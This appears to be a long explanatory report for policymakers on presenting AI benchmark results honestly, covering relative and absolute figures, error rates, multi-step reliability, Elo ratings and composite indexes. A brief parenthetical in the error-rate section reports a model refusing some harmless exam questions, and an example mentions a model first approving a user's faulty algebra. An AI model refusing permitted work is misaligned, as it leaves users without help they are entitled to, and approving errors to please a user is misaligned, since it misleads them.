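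The most relevant experiment concerns the word "doubled". *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* asked people whether they would recommend a medication, and told some of them that it doubled the risk of breast cancer. The share recommending it fell by more than two thirds when respondents got only the relative figure, and by less when they saw the absolute risks, which were very low even after doubling. The same respondents reacted identically to relative and absolute versions of a fact about heart disease, perhaps because the true rate of heart disease was close to what they already assumed.

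That suggests the harm comes from not knowing the starting level, and a trial with dentists supports this. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, 4 of every 100 untreated patients would lose several teeth. Treatment cut this by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics, so 1 or 2 patients in 100 would benefit. Many dentists who saw the percentages answered 25 or 50. Slightly fewer of those who saw absolute numbers got it wrong, but most still did, because they too ignored the 4 in 100. So replacing a ratio with a difference is not enough, because readers also need to be given the starting figure and to notice it.

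### Ratio bias and the choice of denominator

People don't always treat "77%", "77 in every 100" and "about three in four" alike, even though they are nearly the same number. Ratio bias is the tendency to judge a chance by its raw count, so 20 in 100 feels larger than 2 in 10. UXmatters' *The Impact Number Formats Have on Judgment and Decision Making* (2011) describes higher counts as generally producing higher perceived risk.

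Some experiments suggest the opposite. In four online studies with 1,039 participants, Pighin (2023) gave people £1 and had them choose between losing part of it for certain and entering a lottery in which they might lose all of it. People avoided the lottery more when its odds were written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 10, than when the same odds were written with larger numbers, such as 10 in 100. The effect disappeared in a variant where one option was clearly better, so it probably matters most in close decisions.

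*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a survey of 2,500 people, also found that format changed people's ratings at every level of risk. It showed the same five death rates as percentages or in one of three frequency formats.

The known biases pull in opposite directions, so nobody can pick the neutral format in advance, but a writer can use the same format for both scores. A fair comparison would be "from 31 in every 100 to 77 in every 100" rather than "from fewer than one in three to 77%". Frequencies out of 100 are a sensible default. Akl and colleagues found that people understood them better than percentages (a difference of 0.69), although only in studies of diagnostic and screening tests. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) also favoured them after a randomised trial about cholesterol drugs, reported in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating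 Risk Reduction*.

### How far this applies to AI summaries

None of the studies in the Cochrane review involved policymakers, and none measured what people went on to do. A later review, *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, takes its results on numerical formats from Akl and colleagues, so it does not supply the missing evidence. The best reason to expect officials to react like everyone else is that Akl and colleagues found no overall difference between health professionals and the public. If doctors are swayed by "cuts the risk by half" despite their medical training, ministers will probably be swayed by "more than double" too.

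The analogy with medicine is weakest in the arithmetic. Medical risks are usually small, so the relative figure nearly always looks bigger than the absolute one. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of mammography screening, which can cut deaths from breast cancer by 25% while saving one woman in 1,000. AI scores range from 0% to 100%. A ratio inflates a gain from 3%, as it does in medicine, but understates a gain from 80%. A rise from 80% to 96% is only "1.2 times the score", although it removes four fifths of the failures. The medical evidence therefore applies best to claims about low scores, and to error rates once scores are high.

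The heart disease result also suggests that a ratio alone may mislead readers of AI reports more than it misleads patients. Most people have some idea how common heart disease is, but hardly anyone outside the field knows what a normal score on ARC-AGI-2 would be, so most readers have no baseline to judge the ratio against.

Companies have a reason to leave out the starting point, and drug makers have the same one. According to *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals*, a Canadian study of 22 advertisements that reported changes in patients' health found that half gave the relative reduction and none gave the absolute one, though 41% contained enough data for a reader to calculate it. Google's announcement similarly gave a ratio in the text and left the reader to find the rest.

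### A template, and when a ratio is fair

A summary of a rise in a percentage score needs the starting score, the final score, the highest achievable score, a human score for comparison and the dates. For a multiple-choice test, it also needs the score expected from guessing.

> Between [date] and [date], [developer]'s models went from solving [start] to [end] of every 100 [plain description of the tasks]. The maximum is [ceiling]. [Which people] solve [how many].

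For the Gemini claim, this gives:

> Between November 2025 and February 2026, Google's Gemini Pro models went from solving 31 to 77 of every 100 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. Every puzzle can be solved by some people with no training, but not everyone can solve them all.

The comparison with people needs the most care. The organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), states that between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. People can therefore solve every puzzle, but "humans score 100%" would be wrong, because a puzzle that only 2 people out of 10 solved would qualify. Individual people's results make a better comparison where they exist. For the first version of the test, two people took the whole private set and scored 97% and 98%. For the third, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on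 ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The template can include a ratio, which is sometimes the most natural way to describe the change. If a council's AI system used to settle 20% of enquiries without staff and now settles 40%, "twice as many" is right because each enquiry matters in itself, the starting share is not tiny, and the new share is still well below 100%. The earlier review *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference* recommends giving a result in more than one form, and "twice as many, 40 in every 100 instead of 20" does this in a few words.

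The ratio should not be applied to other tasks, though. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* (Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra et al., 2013) notes that a drug's relative effect tends to be more consistent across groups of patients than its absolute effect. A doctor can therefore apply "cuts the risk by half" to a patient whose risk is higher or lower than in the trial. Ratios between benchmark scores don't have this consistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 2.5 times as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as its predecessor but slightly fewer MMMU Pro questions. The predecessor already had 81% on MMMU Pro, so even a perfect score would have been only 1.2 times as high.

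## Choose between the success rate and the error rate

When a model's test score rises from 98% to 99%, a press officer can truthfully call it a gain of one percentage point or a halving of the errors. The first description makes the new model sound much like the old one, while the second makes it sound twice as dependable. The error rate is just 100% minus the success rate, so the two rates give the same information, and the choice between them should depend on what the reader is deciding.

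Suppose a tax office is considering using a model to answer a million letters a year. With a 98% success rate, the model would send out 20,000 wrong answers, and with 99% it would send out 10,000. If each wrong answer costs £50 to correct, the total cost falls from £1 million to £500,000. That cost is the number of letters times the error rate times the cost per error, so halving the error rate halves it, and "half the errors" is a fair description for this office.

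A mathematician who uses a model to look for proofs is in the opposite position. A failed attempt wastes little of her time if she can spot it quickly, and a single success may be very valuable. If the model goes from proving 3% of her conjectures to proving 6%, she gets twice as many proofs. The error rate falls only from 97% to 94%, so "3% fewer errors" would greatly understate the improvement.

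Many offices will have a person check the model's work. A clerk who reads every letter before it goes out takes about as long whether the model gets two letters in a hundred wrong or one. Halving the errors saves some time on corrections, but the office saves a lot of time only when errors are rare enough that it can stop reading every letter. A useful briefing would therefore state what error rate the office could accept without checking, and whether the model has reached it.

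### Tasks with many steps

Errors also matter more when a task has many steps that must all succeed. If each step fails with probability e, regardless of what happens at the other steps, the chance of completing all n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps completes a 20-step task 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Raising its success rate per step by 4 points, to 99%, raises its success rate on the whole task by 46 points, to 82%.

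The same formula gives the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen probability q:

1. Set the chance of success equal to q, so (1 − e)ⁿ = q.
2. Take logarithms of both sides, so n × log(1 − e) = log q.
3. Divide, so n = log q ÷ log(1 − e).

With a 1% failure rate per step and q at 50%, n is −0.693 ÷ −0.01005, or just under 69. The model can therefore attempt tasks of up to 68 steps and succeed more often than not.

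| Failures per 100 steps | Chance of completing 20 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 2 | 67% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 1 | 82% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.5 | 90% | 138 steps | 44 steps |

Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task. When e is small, log(1 − e) is very close to −e, so n is about 0.69 ÷ e for a 50% chance of success and 0.22 ÷ e for 80%. This is the best argument for quoting error rates near the top of a scale. The rise from 98% to 99% is a single point on the test, but under these assumptions it lets the model do jobs twice as long. (Time horizons, which a later section covers, measure task length directly.)

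*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks by treating each answer as a long chain of tokens that all have to be right. It suggests that the quantity underlying a score may be its "number of nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points and going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, but each step multiplies the length of task a model can complete by about ten.

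The value of extra nines of accuracy depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants it to be right within that interval, so the benefit of further improvement runs out as accuracy approaches 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can do at a tolerable error rate, so the benefit has no upper limit. They estimate that halving the error rate through more training computation alone would take roughly 90 times as much computation.

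### Steps are rarely independent

On real tasks, a model can sometimes notice its own mistake and recover, which makes the formula too pessimistic. In an example from OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the model first approves a user's faulty algebra, then puts the answer back into the equation, sees that it doesn't work and finds the error.

Steps also differ in difficulty, so the formula overestimates the model's chance of completing the task if the writer uses the average success rate per step. If 19 steps never fail and one succeeds half the time, the average step succeeds 97.5% of the time. The formula then gives a 60% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 50%.

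There is good recent evidence that failures can also repeat. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model tried every question six times, and the researchers used the results to work out how often it would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

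The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the 16-in-a-row measure. The third column below shows the 16-in-a-row score that the formula predicts from the single-try score, assuming the tries are independent.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right, if independent | All 16 right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
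| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The models do far better than the formula predicts because they tend to fail the same questions each time. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on one try and 97.5% right four times in a row, so on nearly every question it was either always right or always wrong.

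That pattern mostly disappears between one variant and the next. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four variants in a group right 80.5% of the time, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures had been unrelated. So the formula is fairly good for a series of similar steps but poor for a task that repeats one identical step. An office that sends a model 20 different letters is closer to the first case. But the exam doesn't measure how often an agent recovers halfway through a long job, because the models answered single questions without tools.

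The exam also shows why error rates are informative near the top. On one try, Claude Opus 5.5 is only 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which sounds like a small difference. In errors, it is 8.8% against 2.2%, or four times as many, and that is a better guide to the gap of 29 points on the 16-in-a-row measure. (A small part of the gap comes from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer some harmless questions.)

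The 2% failure rate is probably higher than the rate in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed. The exam also doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people. The people who tested the questions, working without calculators, averaged 91% on the one question they tried from each group, and nobody measured whether they could get 16 right in a row.

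### How "fewer errors" misleads

"45% fewer errors" could mean a fall from 20 errors in every 100 answers to 11, or from 20 in every 10,000 to 11. The first would change how an organisation uses the model, while the second might pass unnoticed. Like "cuts the risk by half" in medicine, the claim leaves out the starting rate. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September, Rakt (2026) wrote in the headline of *GPT-6 Sol vient de sortir*, an article on a French technology site, that the new model made half as many errors and cost half as much. The headline gave neither a starting error rate nor the name of a test.

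A second problem appears when scores approach 100%, because a few bad questions can then account for most of the errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 10 of them. A model that makes 10 real mistakes will score 98%, because the testers also mark it wrong on the 10 faulty questions. If they then correct the key, its recorded errors halve although the model hasn't changed. A perfect model tested before the correction would score 99%, and its developers would announce "half the errors" even though it made no real mistakes.

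Ten faulty questions in 1,000 would be a good result by current standards, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed. Kelly and colleagues checked the 251 groups of questions that people had found easy enough, and threw out 115 of them for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. Most of the answers still marked wrong look like real mistakes, since another AI model flagged only about 3% of them as possibly right.

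Small differences in the error rate also sound large. GPT-6.2 Astra made nearly a third fewer errors on single tries than GPT-6 Astra (2.2% against 3.2%), but each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way.

Finally, an error rate counts every error equally, however serious it is. If a model that drafts letters puts two spaces after a full stop in 2 letters out of 10,000, and its successor does so in 1, "half the errors" is correct but unimportant. Wrong drug doses at the same rate would matter a great deal. A rare harm can also matter at very high volume. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, forecasts that the new model will produce forbidden sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5, in 0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%. OpenAI reasonably calls the absolute rate low, but over a billion replies the difference would be 200,000 extra violations.

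### Rewriting a claim from an announcement

In its May 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI claimed that the model made 52.5% fewer "hallucinated claims" (false statements presented as fact) than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about subjects like medicine, law and finance. It also said the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate for either reduction.

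OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) provides the missing details, including a chart of the rates and an explanation of how OpenAI measured them. OpenAI used prompts on which models are especially likely to hallucinate, and it warns that the rates do not reflect ordinary use. An AI grader with web access then checked the responses for errors. The flagged conversations are also limited to cases that earlier models got wrong, so a new model that makes different mistakes could do better on them without being more accurate overall.

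With its denominator restored, the high-stakes claim would read:

> OpenAI chose difficult medical, legal and financial questions because models often get them wrong. On these questions, [X] of every 100 factual claims by GPT-5.5 Instant were false, compared with [Y] for GPT-5.3 Instant. These rates do not describe everyday use.

The writer takes X and Y from the chart, and can check them by confirming that Y is about 2.1 times X.

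The words "factual claims" are essential because the system card also reports the share of responses that contain at least one error. Three months later, OpenAI used this second measure for a headline figure. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the share of responses containing a factual error was about 68% lower for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. The article's summary describes this as "68% fewer factual errors", which is a different quantity.

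The formula for chained steps shows how the share of false claims differs from the share of responses that contain an error. Suppose each response makes 20 claims and errors are independent. If 2% of claims are wrong, 33 responses in 100 contain an error. If 1% are wrong, 18 do, so halving the number of false claims cuts the number of faulty responses by 45%. Shortening responses to 10 claims, with 2% still wrong, also brings the number down to 18. OpenAI tuned the August model for shorter answers, so part of the 68% may come from brevity. Combining the 68% with the May figure to claim a fall of 85% since GPT-5.3 Instant would be misleading.

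Even a claim that includes both rates may need to explain what they are percentages of. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on its test of factual knowledge fell from 60% to 54%. This rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right, and shows how often it gave a wrong answer instead of, for example, admitting that it didn't know. A minister would probably take it to mean that more than half the model's answers are false. A fair version is "when GPT-6.1 Sol failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 54 times in 100, down from 60 in 100 for GPT-6 Sol".

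That version leaves out part of the improvement, because the share of right answers also rose by 8 points. If that share had gone from 50% to 58%, for example, false answers would have fallen from 30 to 23 in every 100 questions. Those two counts of false answers would be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

### Beef and miles per gallon

Success and error rates can affect people differently even when no ratio is involved. Psychologists use the term attribute framing for describing a feature in either positive or negative terms. Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, had consumers rate ground beef labeled "75% lean" or "25% fat". According to Coglode's *Framing*, a web summary of the research, 96 people took part, half with each label, and rated the quality out of 7. The "lean" beef got better ratings, although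 both labels described the same meat. The effect was smaller when people tasted the beef.

By analogy, describing a model as "right 98% of the time" will probably win it more support than "wrong 2% of the time", especially among officials who have never used it. If experience weakens the effect for AI as it did for beef, showing readers two or three of the model's actual failures may help more than neutral wording. This is a guess based on a study of shoppers.

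An experiment on cars is more directly useful, because it changed people's decisions by inverting a measure. Americans judge fuel economy in miles per gallon, and Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University suspected that this makes them misjudge how much fuel a more efficient car saves. Over 10,000 miles, going from 18 to 28 miles per gallon saves 198 gallons, while going from 34 to 50 saves 94. When Larrick and Soll asked 77 students to rank five such changes by fuel saved, 60% ranked them by the gain in miles per gallon, and 1% got the order right.

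They then asked 171 adults which cars a town should replace. The town has 100 cars that get 15 miles per gallon and 100 that get 34, and it can replace either the first group with cars that get 19 or the second with cars that get 44. Replacing the less efficient cars saves about 14,000 gallons a year, compared with under 7,000 for the others. Of the people who saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose to replace the less efficient cars. Among those who also saw gallons per 100 miles, 64% did.

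The number of tasks a model attempts per failure measures reliability in the way miles per gallon measures fuel economy. It is 50 at a 98% success rate, 100 at 99% and 200 at 99.5%. The step from 100 to 200 looks twice as big as the step from 50 to 100, but it prevents 5 failures per 1,000 tasks, while the earlier step prevents 10. Failures per 100 tasks, like gallons per 100 miles, are the better figure for a decision about cost because failures can be added up across tasks.

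Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency*, a post on a psychology teaching blog, points out that miles per gallon is still useful for telling drivers whether they can get home before refuelling. Similarly, tasks between failures is the natural figure for someone who wants to know how long a model can work unattended. According to the post, US fuel labels now give both miles per gallon and gallons per distance, though gallons per distance is less prominent.

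### Give both figures as counts

A summary should state successes and failures as counts out of the same number, with the old count next to the new one, such as "right 98 times in 100, up from 96; wrong 2 times in 100, down from 4". If there is room for only one, failures are the better choice when the decision involves high volumes, serious mistakes or long chains of steps, and successes are better when a failed attempt has minor consequences.

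An error count should specify whether it is per claim, per response or per task, because these rates can change by different amounts. The denominator should also be large enough that rounding doesn't distort the change. For example, OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 includes a fall of "roughly 40%" in unacceptable replies about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%, but the rounded rates give a fall of only a third. The summary should also say if the testers picked hard cases or if the errors are trivial.

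| Original claim | As counts |
|---|---|
| A score rises from 98% to 99% | Wrong on 1 question in 100, was 2 in 100 |
| GPT-5.6: forbidden sexual content up 40% | About 70 replies in 100,000, was 50 in 100,000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant: 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims | [X] false claims in every 100 on deliberately difficult questions, was [Y] |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: 97.8% on Humanity's First Exam | Wrong about 2 times in 100 on easy questions chosen to catch AI models out; right 16 times in a row on 92 groups of questions in 100 |

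## Report Elo ratings and composite indexes

"Model A is 60 Elo points ahead of model B" is hard to interpret without a conversion that few readers can do in their heads. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess players, and AI leaderboards now use it for contests between models. If d is the first model's rating minus the second's, the first model's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

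A rating gap of zero gives 1 / (1 + 1), an even chance. A draw counts as half a win.

| Rating gap | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 points | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 points | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 points | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A model rated 60 points above another should win about 59 of 100 contests between them, which most people would call a slight edge. The formula can also convert a win rate P into a rating gap, d = 400 × log₁₀(P ÷ (1 − P)), so a model that wins 55% of the time against another is about 35 points ahead of it.

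### Why "20% higher Elo" means nothing

A model's chance of beating another depends on the gap in points between their Elo ratings, not the percentage difference. Ratings of 600 and 500, 1,200 and 1,000, and 1,500 and 1,250 all differ by 20%, but the higher-rated model's chances of winning are 64%, 76% and 81%, because the gaps are 100, 200 and 250 points.

The percentage also depends on where the leaderboard's operators set the zero. If they added 1,000 points to every rating, the predictions would stay the same, but a lead of 1,500 to 1,250 would become 2,500 to 2,250, shrinking from 20% to 11%. For the same reason, "the first model to pass 1,500" is a milestone only in that leaderboard's numbering.

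A ratio of odds is meaningful, unlike a ratio of Elo ratings. The Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same mathematics as Elo, gives each contestant a strength, s = 10^(rating/400). The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so doubling a contestant's strength doubles its odds of winning against any opponent. Adding 1,000 points to every rating multiplies every strength by the same amount, which leaves the ratios between strengths unchanged. The strength scale also has a true zero, since a contestant with no strength would always lose.

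"Twice as strong" is a poor phrase for a briefing because a win rate is easier to understand and harder to exaggerate. A model with twice the strength of its rival is 120 Elo points ahead and beats it 67 times in 100. If the rival beats some weaker model 90 times in 100, the stronger model will beat that one about 95 times in 100, so the doubling makes little difference there.

### What the winner has won

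In chess, being good at the game and winning are almost the same thing, so a rating measures what people care about. For AI models, whether a rating does this depends on the contest. Lewis points out that a model that beat another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests would not be 1,000 times better at coding.

Arena, the best-known AI leaderboard, relies on votes from the public. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched it as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the more helpful answer, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. Voters get no indication of which model wrote which answer, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors.

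A win therefore records a user's preference. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not know which answer is right, and may choose the clearer or friendlier one. Ratings also depend on the mix of questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that some models may fit the formats and subjects popular on the site too closely, and so do worse elsewhere.

A preference rate can also hide a large difference. Suppose 70% of the questions are so easy that both answers are equally good and voters choose at random. A model that wins 97% of the remaining questions will win 64% overall, a lead of 100 Elo points. A model that voters slightly prefer on every question could have the same lead. An official who wants help with difficult questions would care a lot about the difference.

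### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the version they preferred. One company tested 27 versions before a release, according to the paper as it appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later in 2025. According to a passage from the paper that Willison, a programmer, quotes on his blog, the researchers had submitted their own model, thought the site was showing it to voters too rarely, and learned about the private tests when they asked why.

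Choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating because every score depends partly on luck. It is like letting a pupil sit the same exam ten times and keep the best mark. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

Arena, as the leaderboard's operators now call themselves, replied that the 100-point gain came from the amount of random variation the researchers chose for their simulation, not from real votes. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also argued that helping a company find its best model is a useful function of a leaderboard, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

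The published margins of error allow a rough estimate of how much picking the best of several versions inflates a rating. The researchers submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1,069 and 1,054. Arena gave the first a margin of 27 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the typical error is about 14 points. The best of ten identical versions would then be rated about 21 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 28 points too high.

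| Estimate of the gain from private testing | Points | Win rate against an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's analysis | 11 | 52% |
| Best of 27 identical versions, with the error above | 28 | 54% |
| Simulation by Singh and colleagues | 100 | 64% |

The true figure is probably much closer to Arena's than to 100, as long as the versions are similar. If they really differ, the best one deserves its higher score, provided the company releases it. Neither side is neutral, since the researchers include staff of Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on public trust.

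Neither side disputes that companies test several versions and that the public sees scores only for released models. Arena promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Writers should look for that label and treat a newly released model's lead of less than about 30 points with caution.

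### State the win rate, the opponent and the judge

A rating gap turns into a sentence like this:

> In blind comparisons on Arena, members of the public preferred [model]'s answer over [opponent]'s about 59 times in 100. The votes show which answer people liked better, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

The opponent should be a model the reader cares about, such as the one the department already uses. If the leaderboard publishes the two models' actual record against each other, that is better than the win rate the formula predicts, because a single rating per model can't capture a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

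A reported win rate should come with the name of the judge, because some "win rates" involve no people. Singh and colleagues also reported that training on Arena's data could improve a model's performance by 112%. Arena objected that this figure came from a different test, Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the parts of the calculation.

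1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so the table is full of gaps.
2. Assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve.
3. Assume that a model's score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One unit above gives 73%, two units above give 88%, and one unit below gives 27%.
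4. Find the values of C, D and α that fit all the scores best. The reasoning is circular on purpose. Epoch AI counts a model as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable models do badly on it, so the calculation has to find both at once.
5. Choose a zero and a unit.

This lets us compare two models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. On the easy test, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, so B is one unit ahead of A. On the hard test, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, so C is one unit ahead of B. C is therefore two units ahead of A, and we would expect A to score about 12% on the hard test.

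Step 3 uses the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. On a test with a slope of 1, one unit of capability corresponds to 174 Elo points.

The fifth step makes ratios of ECI values meaningless. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, although neither the model nor its test results changed that much. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the current scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on it, so someone could call it 18% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored 54 and appeared 80% more capable.

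IQ works the same way. Psychologists set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 150 does not mean that a person is 50% cleverer than average.

An ECI value is useful when the writer translates it back into test results, because a minister can use the percentage of problems a model solved but not a difference of a few ECI points. In a table from Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 solved 78% of the problems in a mock high-school mathematics competition and 19% of FrontierMath. A version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 139 solved 8% of FrontierMath.

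Small differences may also be noise. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134, with a range of 130 to 139, and fixes the June version at 130. The index alone is weak evidence that the newer version was better.

### Are equal steps on the index really equal?

Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other measures need not rise linearly with ECI. When the index launched, for instance, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

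Lewis thinks linearity is an assumption, not a finding. The equal steps come from the curve in step 3, which is a convention. Under that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 73% on every benchmark, whatever skill it tests. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but would put the models at different distances from each other.

This choice hardly affects the order of the models or the general shape of the chart. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks. It is therefore reasonable to say that one model is well ahead of another on ECI, or that scores have risen steadily for years. It is riskier to say that one year's gain was twice as large as another's, though newspapers report claims like this.

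### Why 65 is not "48% more intelligent" than 44

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index, which averages results on a set of benchmarks. In November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder 44. Claude's score is about 48% higher, but that does not mean Claude is 48% more intelligent.

The percentage lead depends on which tests are in the average, so it can change even when the models don't. Suppose, for simplicity, that the index averages ten equally weighted tests. If the company added five easy tests on which both models scored 95%, the averages would become 75 and 61, and the lead would fall to 23%. If it instead added five very hard tests on which Claude scored 10% and Muse Wonder 2%, the averages would be about 47 and 30, and the lead would rise to 56%.

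For example, Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of the index in October 2026. dprkay (2026) remarks in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, that some earlier versions gave plainly silly scores to new models such as GPT-6 Astra. This is one reader's opinion, but it is a reminder that an index's makers also have to judge whether its results look sensible.

An averaged index is still useful for a rough ranking, and it is easier to explain than item response theory. A fair way to report one is "Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 65 out of 100 across many tests, and Muse Wonder averaged 44". If the reader has a particular use in mind, the two or three component tests closest to that use are better evidence than the average.

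### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

On 5 November 2026 METR published a finding that depends on an index having equal steps. The Associated Press began its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It explained further down that this refers to "well specified tasks", meaning tasks with a clear goal and a clear way to check the result.

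According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes some of Anthropic's internal benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained 1.9 times as many points per year since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

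Other reasonable choices give other ratios. METR's own alternatives ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, a range also reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The ratio depends a good deal on when the analyst assumes the pace changed. Anthropic published two such estimates in April, when it released a much stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it came one model later, with Opus 4.6. The second increase is larger mostly because of a single very good result.

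| Who made the estimate, and how | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, range across other choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic in April, change at Opus 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic in April, change at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| dprkay, a one-off jump at Mythos as well as a faster pace | 1.6 |

Nearly every estimate is above 1, so some acceleration in the index is likely. A doubling is much less certain. METR's staff said they would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

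#### What the ratio assumes

The scale's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect the ratio between the two paces, which would still be 1.9 if Anthropic doubled every value or added 100 to it. But the old pace comes from the lower part of the scale and the new pace from the upper part, so the ratio is only right if a point represents the same gain in capability in both.

In Anthropic's April figures, the increase from 15.5 to 28.8 is a 1.9-fold speed-up if every point stands for the same amount of progress. If a point in the upper part of the scale stood for three quarters as much progress as a point lower down, the speed-up would be 1.4-fold. If it stood for half as much, there would be no speed-up.

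Lewis gives a reason why points might change in value, based on an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Around then, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and researchers released many new benchmarks, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills those models had. The score may therefore have risen faster than the models' general ability, just as a school's overall marks would rise faster than its pupils' general education if it added several music exams in the year it hired a music teacher.

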